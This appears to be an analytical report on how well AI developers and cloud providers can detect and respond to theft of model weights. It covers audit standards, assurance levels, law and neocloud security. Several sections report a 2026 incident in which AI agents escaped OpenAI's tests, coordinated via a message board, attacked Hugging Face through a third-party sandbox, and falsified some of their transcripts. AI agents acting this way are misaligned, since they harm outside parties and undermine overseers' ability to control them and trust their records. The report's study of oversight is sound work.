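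Mandiant also separates the outsiders who inform victims from the attackers who do so.

| Who first revealed the breach | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware gangs tell their victims about the breach because they want to be paid. A thief who wants to use a model privately has no such reason, so any comparison with weight theft should exclude breaches that victims learned of from the attacker. Among the remaining cases, victims found about 60% themselves and heard of about 40% from someone else. The median dwell time was nine days when the victim noticed first and 25 days when an outsider did.

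These figures cover organisations whose targeted attacks Mandiant investigated. They come from more than 16 industries, with technology companies the largest group at 17%, according to Kutscher. A frontier developer whose own staff stopped an intruder in an hour would probably never call Mandiant, so the sample leaves out many intrusions that were stopped quickly and may make a good security team look slower than it is. The sample also leaves out breaches that nobody discovered, which may make detection look faster than it is, and this omission probably matters more for weight theft.

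Some of the investigated breaches also remain partly unexplained. Mandiant describes intruders who cleared logs and disguised changes to files, so investigators could barely reconstruct what had been taken. A victim in that position may have to assume the worst and disclose it. A developer might have to tell governments and customers that a model may have been stolen.

### How much does silence prove?

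Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a certain developer's weights, and a 30% chance that the public would know by now if a theft had happened. The 30% could come from a 60% chance that someone discovers the theft and a 50% chance that the discovery then becomes public.

Suppose thieves have taken the weights of 100 out of 1,000 developers in this position, and 30 of those thefts have been in the news. The observer can't distinguish the other 70 victims from the 900 developers that lost nothing. Of the 970 developers with no reported theft, 70 are victims, so hearing nothing lowers the observer's estimate that a developer's weights were stolen only from 10% to about 7%.

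In general, if *p* is the estimate before considering the silence and *d* is the chance that a theft would be public by now, the new estimate is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Chance that a theft would be public | Estimate after silence, starting from 10% | Estimate after silence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 28% |
| 30% | 7% | 23% |
| 60% | 4% | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% |

The lack of public reports is good evidence only if the truth lies near the bottom of the table, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. One reason is that thefts take time to become public. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, more than 21 months after his first upload. If a comparable thief had started copying weights in the summer of 2026, we shouldn't expect to have read about it yet, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence about thefts that recent.

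Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a stolen model from its behaviour. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based companies had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which doesn't require access to the other model's weights. A rival's model that sounds like Claude may therefore have been distilled from it, and the resemblance alone wouldn't show that the weights had been stolen.

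The result for one developer can also be falsely reassuring about the whole field. If ten developers each started with a 10% risk of theft, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft among them would be 65%. If no thefts were reported at any of the ten, that chance would still be 53%.

Developers could make their silence stronger evidence that no theft has occurred by committing to publish any theft within, say, 90 days of discovering it. If outsiders trusted that commitment, the chance of publication would depend almost entirely on detection. In the example above, *d* would rise from 30% to 60% for thefts old enough to have been found and reported, and continued silence would lower the estimate to about 4%. Raising *d* further would require better detection.

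### Why careless insiders fill the public record

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge in Ding's case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding used personal accounts and then presented himself to investors as the head of a competing company. xAI alleges that Li copied files three days before resigning to join a rival. In both cases, the evidence pointed to a named person whom a Californian court could reach.

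A foreign intelligence service would avoid most of this. It would have no reason to appear at an investor conference, and the victim would have no one it could easily sue. Company lawyers may see little benefit in announcing a loss the company can't recover, and government investigators may not want the thief to know what they have learned. That fits what RAND's interviewees said about top-level state attacks.

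This selection can badly distort the record. If careless insiders and careful spies each carried out ten thefts, and half of the insiders' thefts but only one in 20 of the spies' became public, the expected number of known thefts would be 5 for insiders and 0.5 for spies. About 91% of the known cases would then involve careless insiders, even though the two groups had stolen equally often.

Insider theft may also actually be more common. Employees already have access, and an engineer who changes jobs may well be tempted to steal, whereas few organisations can mount a serious operation against a frontier developer. We can't tell from the known cases how much of the pattern comes from this and how much from selection. They still justify testing for insider theft, since even an unsophisticated thief went unnoticed at Google for more than a year. But a developer that tuned its alerts to people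 like Ding and Li would be preparing for the thieves who are easiest to catch.

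## What can auditors and investigators with inside access establish?

An investigator inside a company can read its alert queue, compare its response plan with what staff did, and question the people who were on duty. How much this proves depends on what the investigator may examine, who can edit the findings, and whether anyone stages a theft to test the company's response.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 check

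Technology companies commonly show customers two security credentials, both of which cover incident response. SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and accredited bodies certify the companies that meet it.

| Stage | SOC 2 criteria | ISO 27001 controls |
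|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitor systems for anomalies that could indicate an attack | Keep and analyse logs; monitor networks and systems for unusual behaviour; give staff a way to report events |
| Triage | Evaluate security events to decide whether they are incidents | Assess events and decide whether they are incidents |
| Containment | Follow a defined programme to understand, contain and fix incidents | Respond according to written procedures |
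| Afterwards | Recover from incidents | Collect and preserve evidence; learn from incidents |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months. An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

Auditors look at practice as well as documents. For a Type 2 report, an auditor might choose 25 incidents from the company's list for the year and check that each has a severity rating, an owner and a record of how staff resolved it. But the list doesn't include thefts that nobody noticed. If a company handled 40 minor incidents well but missed the theft of a model checkpoint, the auditor could read all 40 records and find nothing wrong.

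Neither standard sets a response time. If a company's policy allows four hours to act on a severe alert, the auditor checks whether staff met that target, even though a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can copy 1.8 terabytes in that time.

The company also has a large say in what the auditor examines. It writes the system description for SOC 2 and sets the boundaries of its ISO 27001 certification, so a developer could obtain both for the service it sells and leave out the research cluster that holds its checkpoints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company can protect its public product well while leaving its weight storage comparatively exposed. An audit of the product would miss that weakness.

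The credentials are still decent evidence that logs exist, that someone handles alerts and that there is a response plan. An assessor should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement, and read the system description and the list of controls that failed the auditor's tests. Some companies also give their auditors the results of a penetration test, but these may not record whether the test triggered an alert.

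### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using extensive non-public information. They want these audits to cover risks including model theft, and to examine incident response protocols, among other things. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits became common.

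"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What a favourable result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of the model, a limited set of internal information, interviews with key staff | No glaring problems, provided the company's statements are true |
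| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, decision records, past incidents, staff from several functions | Practice matched policy in the areas the auditor sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | The auditor would probably have found most concealment and corner-cutting |
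| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | The auditor would probably have found deliberate deception too |

The access that Brundage and colleagues describe at each level suggests how an auditor could test incident response, though they don't set out a procedure for doing so. At AAL-1, the auditor could read the response plan and ask staff who is allowed to stop a training run. This would expose a plan that names an abolished post, as in the Friday-night exercise, but the auditor would have to take the staff's answers largely on trust.

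An AAL-2 auditor could pick an old alert, follow it through the escalation log, and interview the people involved. For example, the auditor could ask OpenAI's on-call staff why they advised against stopping the run on June 27. The auditor would still have to assume that the sampled incidents were typical and that nobody was hiding others.

At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues include continuous access to relevant internal security communications, so an auditor could watch the company make decisions and see how long an order took during a live incident. The auditor could probably insist on an unannounced test with a dummy checkpoint, since AAL-3 gives the auditor authority to examine any system or process. At AAL-4, several teams would inspect without warning and attack the verification tools, which would make it hard for a company to appear more prepared than it is.

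A higher assurance level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, and that conclusion could be that the company's incident response is terrible. A higher level doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the response live.

Brundage and colleagues say incident response changes slowly and suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year, with extra reviews after serious incidents. That schedule seems right for the plan and the chain of command. Alert rules can change overnight, so the continuous automated checks that Brundage and colleagues recommend for fast-changing systems suit them better.

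In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The most relevant inside assessment since then is METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The assessment shows that rival developers will admit the same outside investigators, but it examined how models behave and didn't test how fast security staff respond.

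### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's review of the July 2026 incident is a good example of negotiated access because the investigators published their terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to work on OpenAI's premises for two days but ended up working there for six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. METR and Redwood say they agreed to leave out the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. They also didn't examine when an alert reached a person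 or who let the tests continue.

| Term | What the investigators had | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI, with nearly all records from July 7 onwards | The May sightings and the July 19 response fell outside it |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | They could reconstruct most of what the agents did |
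| Models | No use of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either | They couldn't rerun the behaviour under other conditions |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | They learned how the records were put together, but not how responders made decisions |
| Editing | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Readers depend on the investigators' statement that, except where noted, no important information is missing |
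| Money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits | They could process far more data than three people could read |

Those credits alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. The review was also close to AAL-1 in length and breadth, although the transcripts gave the investigators an unusually detailed view of the agents.

The part of the investigators' work that best serves as a model for future audits was checking whether they had the full record. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded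 that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of events "shifted greatly" with the fuller data, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

An auditor of incident response could use this method by choosing alerts at random from the monitoring tool's raw output, rather than from a list of incidents that staff had recorded, and tracing each alert to the person who dealt with it. This would reveal alerts that nobody read, which the usual SOC 2 sample can miss. It wouldn't detect a theft that raised no alert.

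The investigators had much less evidence for the days before July 7. They saw one transcript from that period and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. Otherwise, they had approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to check their own estimates. An audit of response times would need exact times for every alert, page and order.

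Three people couldn't read all the material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They thought a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them but weren't confident they would have detected it. A future review could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, if the company under investigation allowed it.

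The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of actions, though all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Anyone investigating an AI agent should therefore compare its transcript with records the agent can't change.

### Who chooses the investigator?

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI decided who investigated and what they saw, even though it had a great deal at stake. Cotra took a similar view, writing afterwards that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

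METR and Redwood knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is little reason to think they are false, since OpenAI had nothing to gain from the finding that about 700 of its agents had joined an attack. The bigger problem is that the agreement didn't cover OpenAI's technical report, so the investigators didn't see it before publication or verify its claims.

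Readers can't check much of OpenAI's report themselves. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as almost entirely prose with a timeline at the end, whereas Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the incident was a conventional failure of safeguards, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions risk "building the company's defense for it". Their chronology covers 64 days and starts with what OpenAI's staff knew.

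This is the better starting point for assessing readiness, because the agents' motives don't explain why the tests resumed on July 7. But Nguyen and colleagues dismiss the agents' behaviour too quickly. Responders saw the agents' message board in June and underestimated it. A detailed account of how agents cooperate could help the next team recognise what an alert means.

METR has asked for more access in future cases: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Most of that access would help explain the model's behavior. To judge the developer's response, an investigator would also need the alert queue, the paging records, the duty roster, the responders' messages from those hours, and interviews with whoever gave or withheld the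 order to stop.

### A review that did judge the response

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts, examined Microsoft's detection and response in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A group linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments.

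The State Department's security team was the first to notice the intrusion. It spotted anomalies on June 15, 2023, and the next day received alerts from a rule it had written. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The department told Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had used ordinary means, such as stolen passwords, and did not discover until June 26 that they were using one of Microsoft's own keys. It raised the case to its highest level of urgency after another day's work, by which time the intruders had been reading some mailboxes for weeks.

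The board interviewed 20 organisations and received extensive briefings and written answers from Microsoft. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the loss of the key and relying on a customer to notice. The board also interviewed other leading cloud providers and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. It could therefore judge Microsoft against its peers, whereas an auditor who only checks a company against its own plan has no outside standard.

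Inside access also exposed an inaccurate public statement. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely root cause. It admitted to the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. At the time of the review, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. A developer whose weights were stolen might also be unable to explain the theft, even with a strong incentive to do so.

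The review took a little over seven months from its announcement, which is slow for AI because a developer could replace both its models and its monitoring in that time. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing on their terms.

Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the review with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to order staff to put security before other priorities. Greene helped create the board and later served on it, so he isn't neutral, but he acknowledges its faults. The board couldn't compel anyone to cooperate. Some companies also feared that CISA, which was closely associated with the board, would pass on what they disclosed while they were still responding to an intrusion. Greene wants the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, to sit outside CISA, and not to review incidents that are still in progress.

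METR and Redwood, by contrast, value bringing investigators in early. A sensible compromise would be to immediately preserve all records and let outsiders study the agents' transcripts, but to delay interviews with responders until they have contained the incident.

The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, before they finished a review of Chinese intrusions into US telecommunications companies. That May, a group of senators asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to re-establish the board, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2025). The administration kept the order that created the board but had appointed no new members by September 2025. A year later, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents.

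A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into OpenAI, according to Nguyen and colleagues. These bodies can demand documents instead of negotiating for them, so they could obtain the messages that METR and Redwood never asked for. But their aim is to decide whether OpenAI broke the law or whether Congress should change it, and they may never publish a usable record of response times.

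### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now oblige large developers to produce some evidence about security. None is mainly about incident response.

| Rules | Evidence they produce | Is the response tested? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A security plan, outside security reviews, red-team tests and reports of serious incidents | Possibly, if the red team records what the defenders do |
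| California's SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports within 15 days | No, only described |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No, only described |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | It depends on what the auditors examine |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories agree to use independent security reviews and red-teaming where appropriate, and to have a security team that monitors alerts and handles breaches. The Code also lists the theft of model weights as a serious breach, which the company should report within five days of learning of it. Of the four, the Code comes closest to requiring a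 test of detection, but it doesn't set a maximum response time or require the company to publish the results.

The EU rules may not cover every model worth stealing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model behind most of the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was released, so the incident may still fall under the rules. The theft of an unreleased checkpoint would leave more doubt about whether they apply.

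California's law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they publish. But the law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model and used it for years without causing such harm, the developer would not have to file the 15-day report.

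SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who might provide better evidence than the frameworks do. An employee would know if alerts went unread every weekend. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither deadline measures how quickly a developer detects an incident, because both start only once the company knows about it. A developer that took a year to notice could still report on time. Reports would show how long detection and containment took if they had to state when the incident began, when the first alert fired and when staff contained it.

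Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily, much as it would in a SOC 2 audit. A developer could make the audit more demanding by committing in its framework to an unannounced annual test in which a team tries to steal a dummy model checkpoint, with a limit on how much of the checkpoint may get out. The auditor would then have a timed record of the test and a clear reason to fail the company if more than that was taken.

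## How prepared are neoclouds?

A developer that trains on rented machines can't always respond to a theft alone. The neocloud may hold some of the logs, employ the only people who can reach a server, or have to agree before anyone removes a disk. If the neocloud rents space in another company's data centre, that company may hold the camera footage. A neocloud's readiness therefore depends partly on what it has agreed to do for each customer.

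### Who controls what on a rented cluster

Cloud companies call this division of security work "shared responsibility". In the *Shared Responsibility Model*, a reference version from NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, the operator controls everything from the building up to the software that runs the servers, and the customer looks after its own applications.

In practice, the split depends on which service the customer buys. The neocloud Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes three services, all on equipment dedicated to a single customer.

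| | Self-managed | Co-managed | Fully managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Data-centre guards, cameras and door checks | The same | The same |
| Network | The customer runs the firewall | Lambda proposes changes and the customer approves them | Rules in the cluster's management software |
| Servers | The customer installs updates and controls users and keys | Shared work | Lambda installs updates and alone has management access |
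| Stored data | The customer controls access | The same, with help from Lambda if the customer approves | The same as co-managed |
| Logs | The customer's own tools | Joint procedures, plus records of what Lambda's staff did | Built into the cluster |
| Who can isolate a server | The customer | The customer, or Lambda under agreed procedures | Lambda |

Lambda doesn't state the information in the last row, but it follows from the access rights in the other rows. A customer of the fully managed service could still stop its own jobs.

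Frontier developers mostly choose something close to the self-managed service. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that they rent whole physical servers and generally give the operator read-only access. This keeps the provider's staff away from the weights and lets the developer isolate a server without asking the provider. But the provider can do little if it notices something wrong and can't reach the developer's staff. Lambda takes no action on its own initiative under its self-managed service.

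Developers that use neoclouds can easily neglect logging. The neocloud Nebius shares responsibility for logging with its customers and leaves them to set up monitoring, according to its *Security you can rely on*. An older Nebius document, *Security checklist*, told customers to collect logs from their own operating systems and write their own response procedure. The U.S. Department of Defense warned in 2024 that cloud customers often wrongly assume the provider handles such tasks. A developer that made this mistake might discover during a theft that nobody had kept the logs.

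The provider's own logs may not go back far either. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of 22 requirements for AI clouds, requires security logs to be kept for at least 30 days. Mandiant's median time to discover espionage is 122 days, about four times as long. The list requires that the platform's operators can read the logs but doesn't require the same for customers. None of its requirements mentions incident response.

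### A theft on rented machines

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a developer's monitoring shows a rented storage server sending data to an unfamiliar address. The table shows what the developer would need from its provider at each step.

| Step | On a fully managed cluster | On a self-managed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out maintenance | **Staff:** someone who knows whether the provider's engineers are moving data | Nothing, unless the developer has given the provider access |
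| Find out who logged in | **Logs** of server logins, including the provider's own staff | Nothing, if the developer kept its own records |
| Isolate the server | **Staff:** an engineer with management access | Nothing, because the developer can block the transfer at its firewall |
| Look for other ways in | **Logs** from the provider's management systems | **Logs** from any equipment the provider still runs |
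| Preserve evidence | **Permission** to keep the machine out of repair and reuse, and **staff** to copy its disks | **Permission** to keep the machine, and **staff** if someone has to remove a disk |
| Check for physical access | **Logs** of door use, and camera footage | The same |
| Rebuild | **Staff** to reinstall the server and the software inside its components | **Staff** to replace any hardware the developer no longer trusts |

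The first three steps decide whether the theft succeeds. Suppose a thief starts copying a one-terabyte file at 1 gigabit per second, and the developer decides an hour later to cut the connection. If the developer's own engineer can cut it in five minutes, the thief gets 49% of the file. If the developer has to wait 50 minutes for the provider, as in the drill that followed the Friday-night exercise, the thief gets 83%.

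A thief might also have a much faster connection. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), the neocloud's annual report to US investors, lists direct connections to its network at 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second. Transferring one terabyte takes 13 minutes at the lowest speed and 20 seconds at the highest. The thief would need to control a machine at the other end of the connection, in a place the customer has chosen, and the storage might not supply data that fast. Still, only a limit on outgoing data could stop such a transfer in time, and the developer has to set that limit on a self-managed cluster.

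Cutting the connection can also lock out the investigators. Lambda's design addresses this with a separate management network, which has its own firewall and a backup link for emergencies. Responders could cut the main connection and still reach the servers. The backup link is slow, so stealing a terabyte of weights through it would take a long time.

The later steps depend on how long the provider keeps its records. Lambda keeps door records for at least a year but promises to keep camera footage for only 90 days. Camera footage exposed Linwei Ding's false badge records at Google. An investigator who started four months after someone misused a badge at a data centre might have the badge record but no footage to check it against.

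Rebuilding a server takes more than reinstalling its operating system. Some servers have network cards with a small built-in computer, whose software survives when the provider wipes the server's disks. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to reinstall that software too before the next customer arrives. A developer should ask for the same after an intrusion, because the intruder could otherwise keep a foothold in a server that seems clean.

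### What neoclouds disclose

CoreWeave has published the most about its incident response. The cybersecurity section of its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *CoreWeave, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), describes written response plans, forensic firms on retainer, cyber insurance and regular penetration tests. Nebius disclosed less in April 2025. It said that it scanned only some of its environments for vulnerabilities and that its processes for containing intrusions, removing intruders and recovering data "exist partly".

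| | CoreWeave, March 2026 | Nebius, April 2025 | Lambda, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response plan | Yes | Yes, with containment and recovery incomplete | Not mentioned |
| Exercises | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though staff receive training | Not mentioned |
| Retained forensic firm | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Outside tests | Penetration testers and other assessors | Consultants who assess the security programme | Summaries of penetration tests, for customers |

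The absence of a practice from a company's documents is weak evidence that the company doesn't do it. CoreWeave has a crisis response team, which may well hold exercises, and Lambda's document is a sales overview, which is unlikely to describe a response plan. Nebius's admission is stronger evidence, but the company may have finished the missing processes since. Nebius now lists six ISO security certificates and a SOC 2 report, but these wouldn't show how fast it responds to incidents.

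CoreWeave also told investors in its annual report that no cybersecurity incident had materially affected its business. This suggests that CoreWeave has not had a disaster, but materiality here is judged by harm to CoreWeave, which had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025. The statement could still be true if a spy had used a researcher's password to copy a customer's checkpoint, because the customer could lose a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars while CoreWeave lost nothing.

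CoreWeave's growth is a better reason for concern. The company went from 32 data centres at the end of 2024 to 43 a year later, and more than doubled the power it used. At least 11 of the 43 were therefore new that year, so an emergency contact list from January would have been missing about a quarter of the sites by December. CoreWeave's security chief briefs the board once a year, with extra updates as needed, so an assessor should ask whether anyone has run a drill at the newest sites.

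### What the contracts cover

Customers can demand more than a provider publishes. A few of CoreWeave's contracts are public because it had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its contract with Meta defines a security incident to include unauthorised use and disclosure, and customer data to include any file the customer creates or stores, which would cover a checkpoint. Many contracts deal with breaches mainly in their terms on personal data, so a developer should check that its own contract defines both terms as broadly as Meta's does.

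In another customer contract, CoreWeave agrees to defend the customer against third-party claims over a security incident, except to the extent that the customer or its users caused it. That clause wouldn't compensate a developer for its own stolen weights. It also gives both companies a reason to argue about the cause while each holds part of the evidence in its logs. If a thief logged in with an engineer's password, the provider would want to show that the customer had been careless, and the customer's lawyers might hold back login records that the provider's responders need. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring both sides to share logs within a fixed time, regardless of fault.

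Notice periods are usually too long to help stop a theft. In 2024 Nebius said it would email customers about an incident within 48 hours, in situations specified in their agreement. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy 21.6 terabytes in that time. Nebius's incident manager had to agree the wording with other staff and pass the message to the support service, which makes sense for a formal notice but not for an urgent warning. A developer also needs a clause under which its analysts and the provider's phone each other as soon as either suspects a theft, even if they don't yet know enough to write the email.

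### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence about neoclouds comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose ClusterMAX rating compares companies that rent out AI chips. For the second version, in November 2025, SemiAnalysis reviewed 84 providers and interviewed more than 140 of their users. Security is one of the rating's ten categories. The software company vCluster counted 142 criteria in the rating, one of which includes its own product for separating customers.

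In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues published the security findings from the third round of testing, ahead of the full rating. From April to July they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. They rented or borrowed the machines as a customer would, compared software versions with public lists of known flaws, and checked whether they could see or reach anything belonging to other customers. They used only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old.

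Nanos and colleagues could see information about other customers at several providers. They could see 532 machines and connections on one network, and 80 machines on another where they were using only four. One provider's monitoring system exposed records from banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, a chain of errors let one customer run programs in another's environment. Nanos and colleagues demonstrated this between two of their own accounts, on equipment also used by a company that sells access to AI models.

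The sample has biases in both directions. Providers that lend machines to a rating firm have an incentive to show their best work, so other clusters could be worse. But one provider said it had handed over its cluster in a rush, before finishing the setup, so its paying customers may have had better protection. Frontier developers are less exposed to most of these faults because they rent whole clusters. The findings are more worrying for smaller developers that keep their weights on shared machines.

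The testers' dealings with the providers matter more for incident response than the flaws they found. In the main cases the testers describe, the provider learned of the problem from them. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency's records fixed the fault within a week, while the one with the chain of errors needed reminders over a few months. Some providers were slow to reply or hostile, and SemiAnalysis then told their customers and investors. Another provider's marketing staff asked twice to have a sentence about the visible machines removed or reworded. Only a handful of the providers automatically tracked new security bulletins, and most of the rest installed updates monthly or less often.

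These are times for repairing a flaw, which can reasonably take days. Nanos and colleagues didn't measure how long a provider takes to notice an intruder or isolate a server. They could easily add this to the next round. With the provider's agreement, they could copy a dummy checkpoint out of a rented cluster, phone the support desk for help halfway through, and time the response.

### Are the largest cloud companies better prepared?

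The largest cloud companies appear to make it easier than neoclouds do for outsiders to report a flaw. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle publish rules that protect researchers who report flaws, and Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious ones. Together AI was the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues knew to run a paid programme, and the others offered at best a contact address. A researcher who happens to find an intrusion is more likely to report it, and to reach someone who understands it, if the company has such a programme.

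The comparison of software versions is less clear. Microsoft's Azure passed four checks that an unnamed lower-rated provider failed completely. But Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum on both clusters tested, even though ClusterMAX rates Azure Gold, its second-highest rating. Only CoreWeave has the highest, Platinum. Since the rating also covers matters such as storage and reliability, it is weak evidence about a provider's security and even weaker evidence about its incident response.

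Despite its size, Microsoft didn't notice the theft of its signing key in 2023 until a customer alerted it. None of this evidence compares how quickly large and small cloud companies detect or contain an intrusion, so it doesn't show that a developer would get a faster response by moving its weights to a bigger provider.

### Modal and the July 2026 incident

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 used a customer's application at Modal, a New York cloud company, as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that the customer had published an interface that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). He said that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way." Modal has an interest in saying so, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report,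 while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face also corrected its own account to make clear that Modal hadn't been hacked.

Under the usual division of responsibility, the fault was the customer's. The customer was also best placed to notice the intruders, because it knew who was supposed to be using the interface. Modal presumably knew which account was running the code, how much computing it used and which addresses it contacted, but it would have had more difficulty judging whether the customer wanted that activity. Citing Axios, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* that the customer was running ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were trying to pass. Programs that probe for weaknesses would therefore have looked normal on that account.

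Modal has less excuse when it comes to the outgoing traffic. A hacking test should attack its own practice targets, so several days of requests from one account to Hugging Face's servers were a clue that Modal could have noticed without knowing anything about the customer's code. Modal could also search its platform for interfaces that anyone can use and warn their owners. The Department of Defense's guidance describes cloud platforms as systems that "do what they're told" without human oversight. A provider that runs thousands of customers' programs can't review each one, but it can automate a few checks like these.

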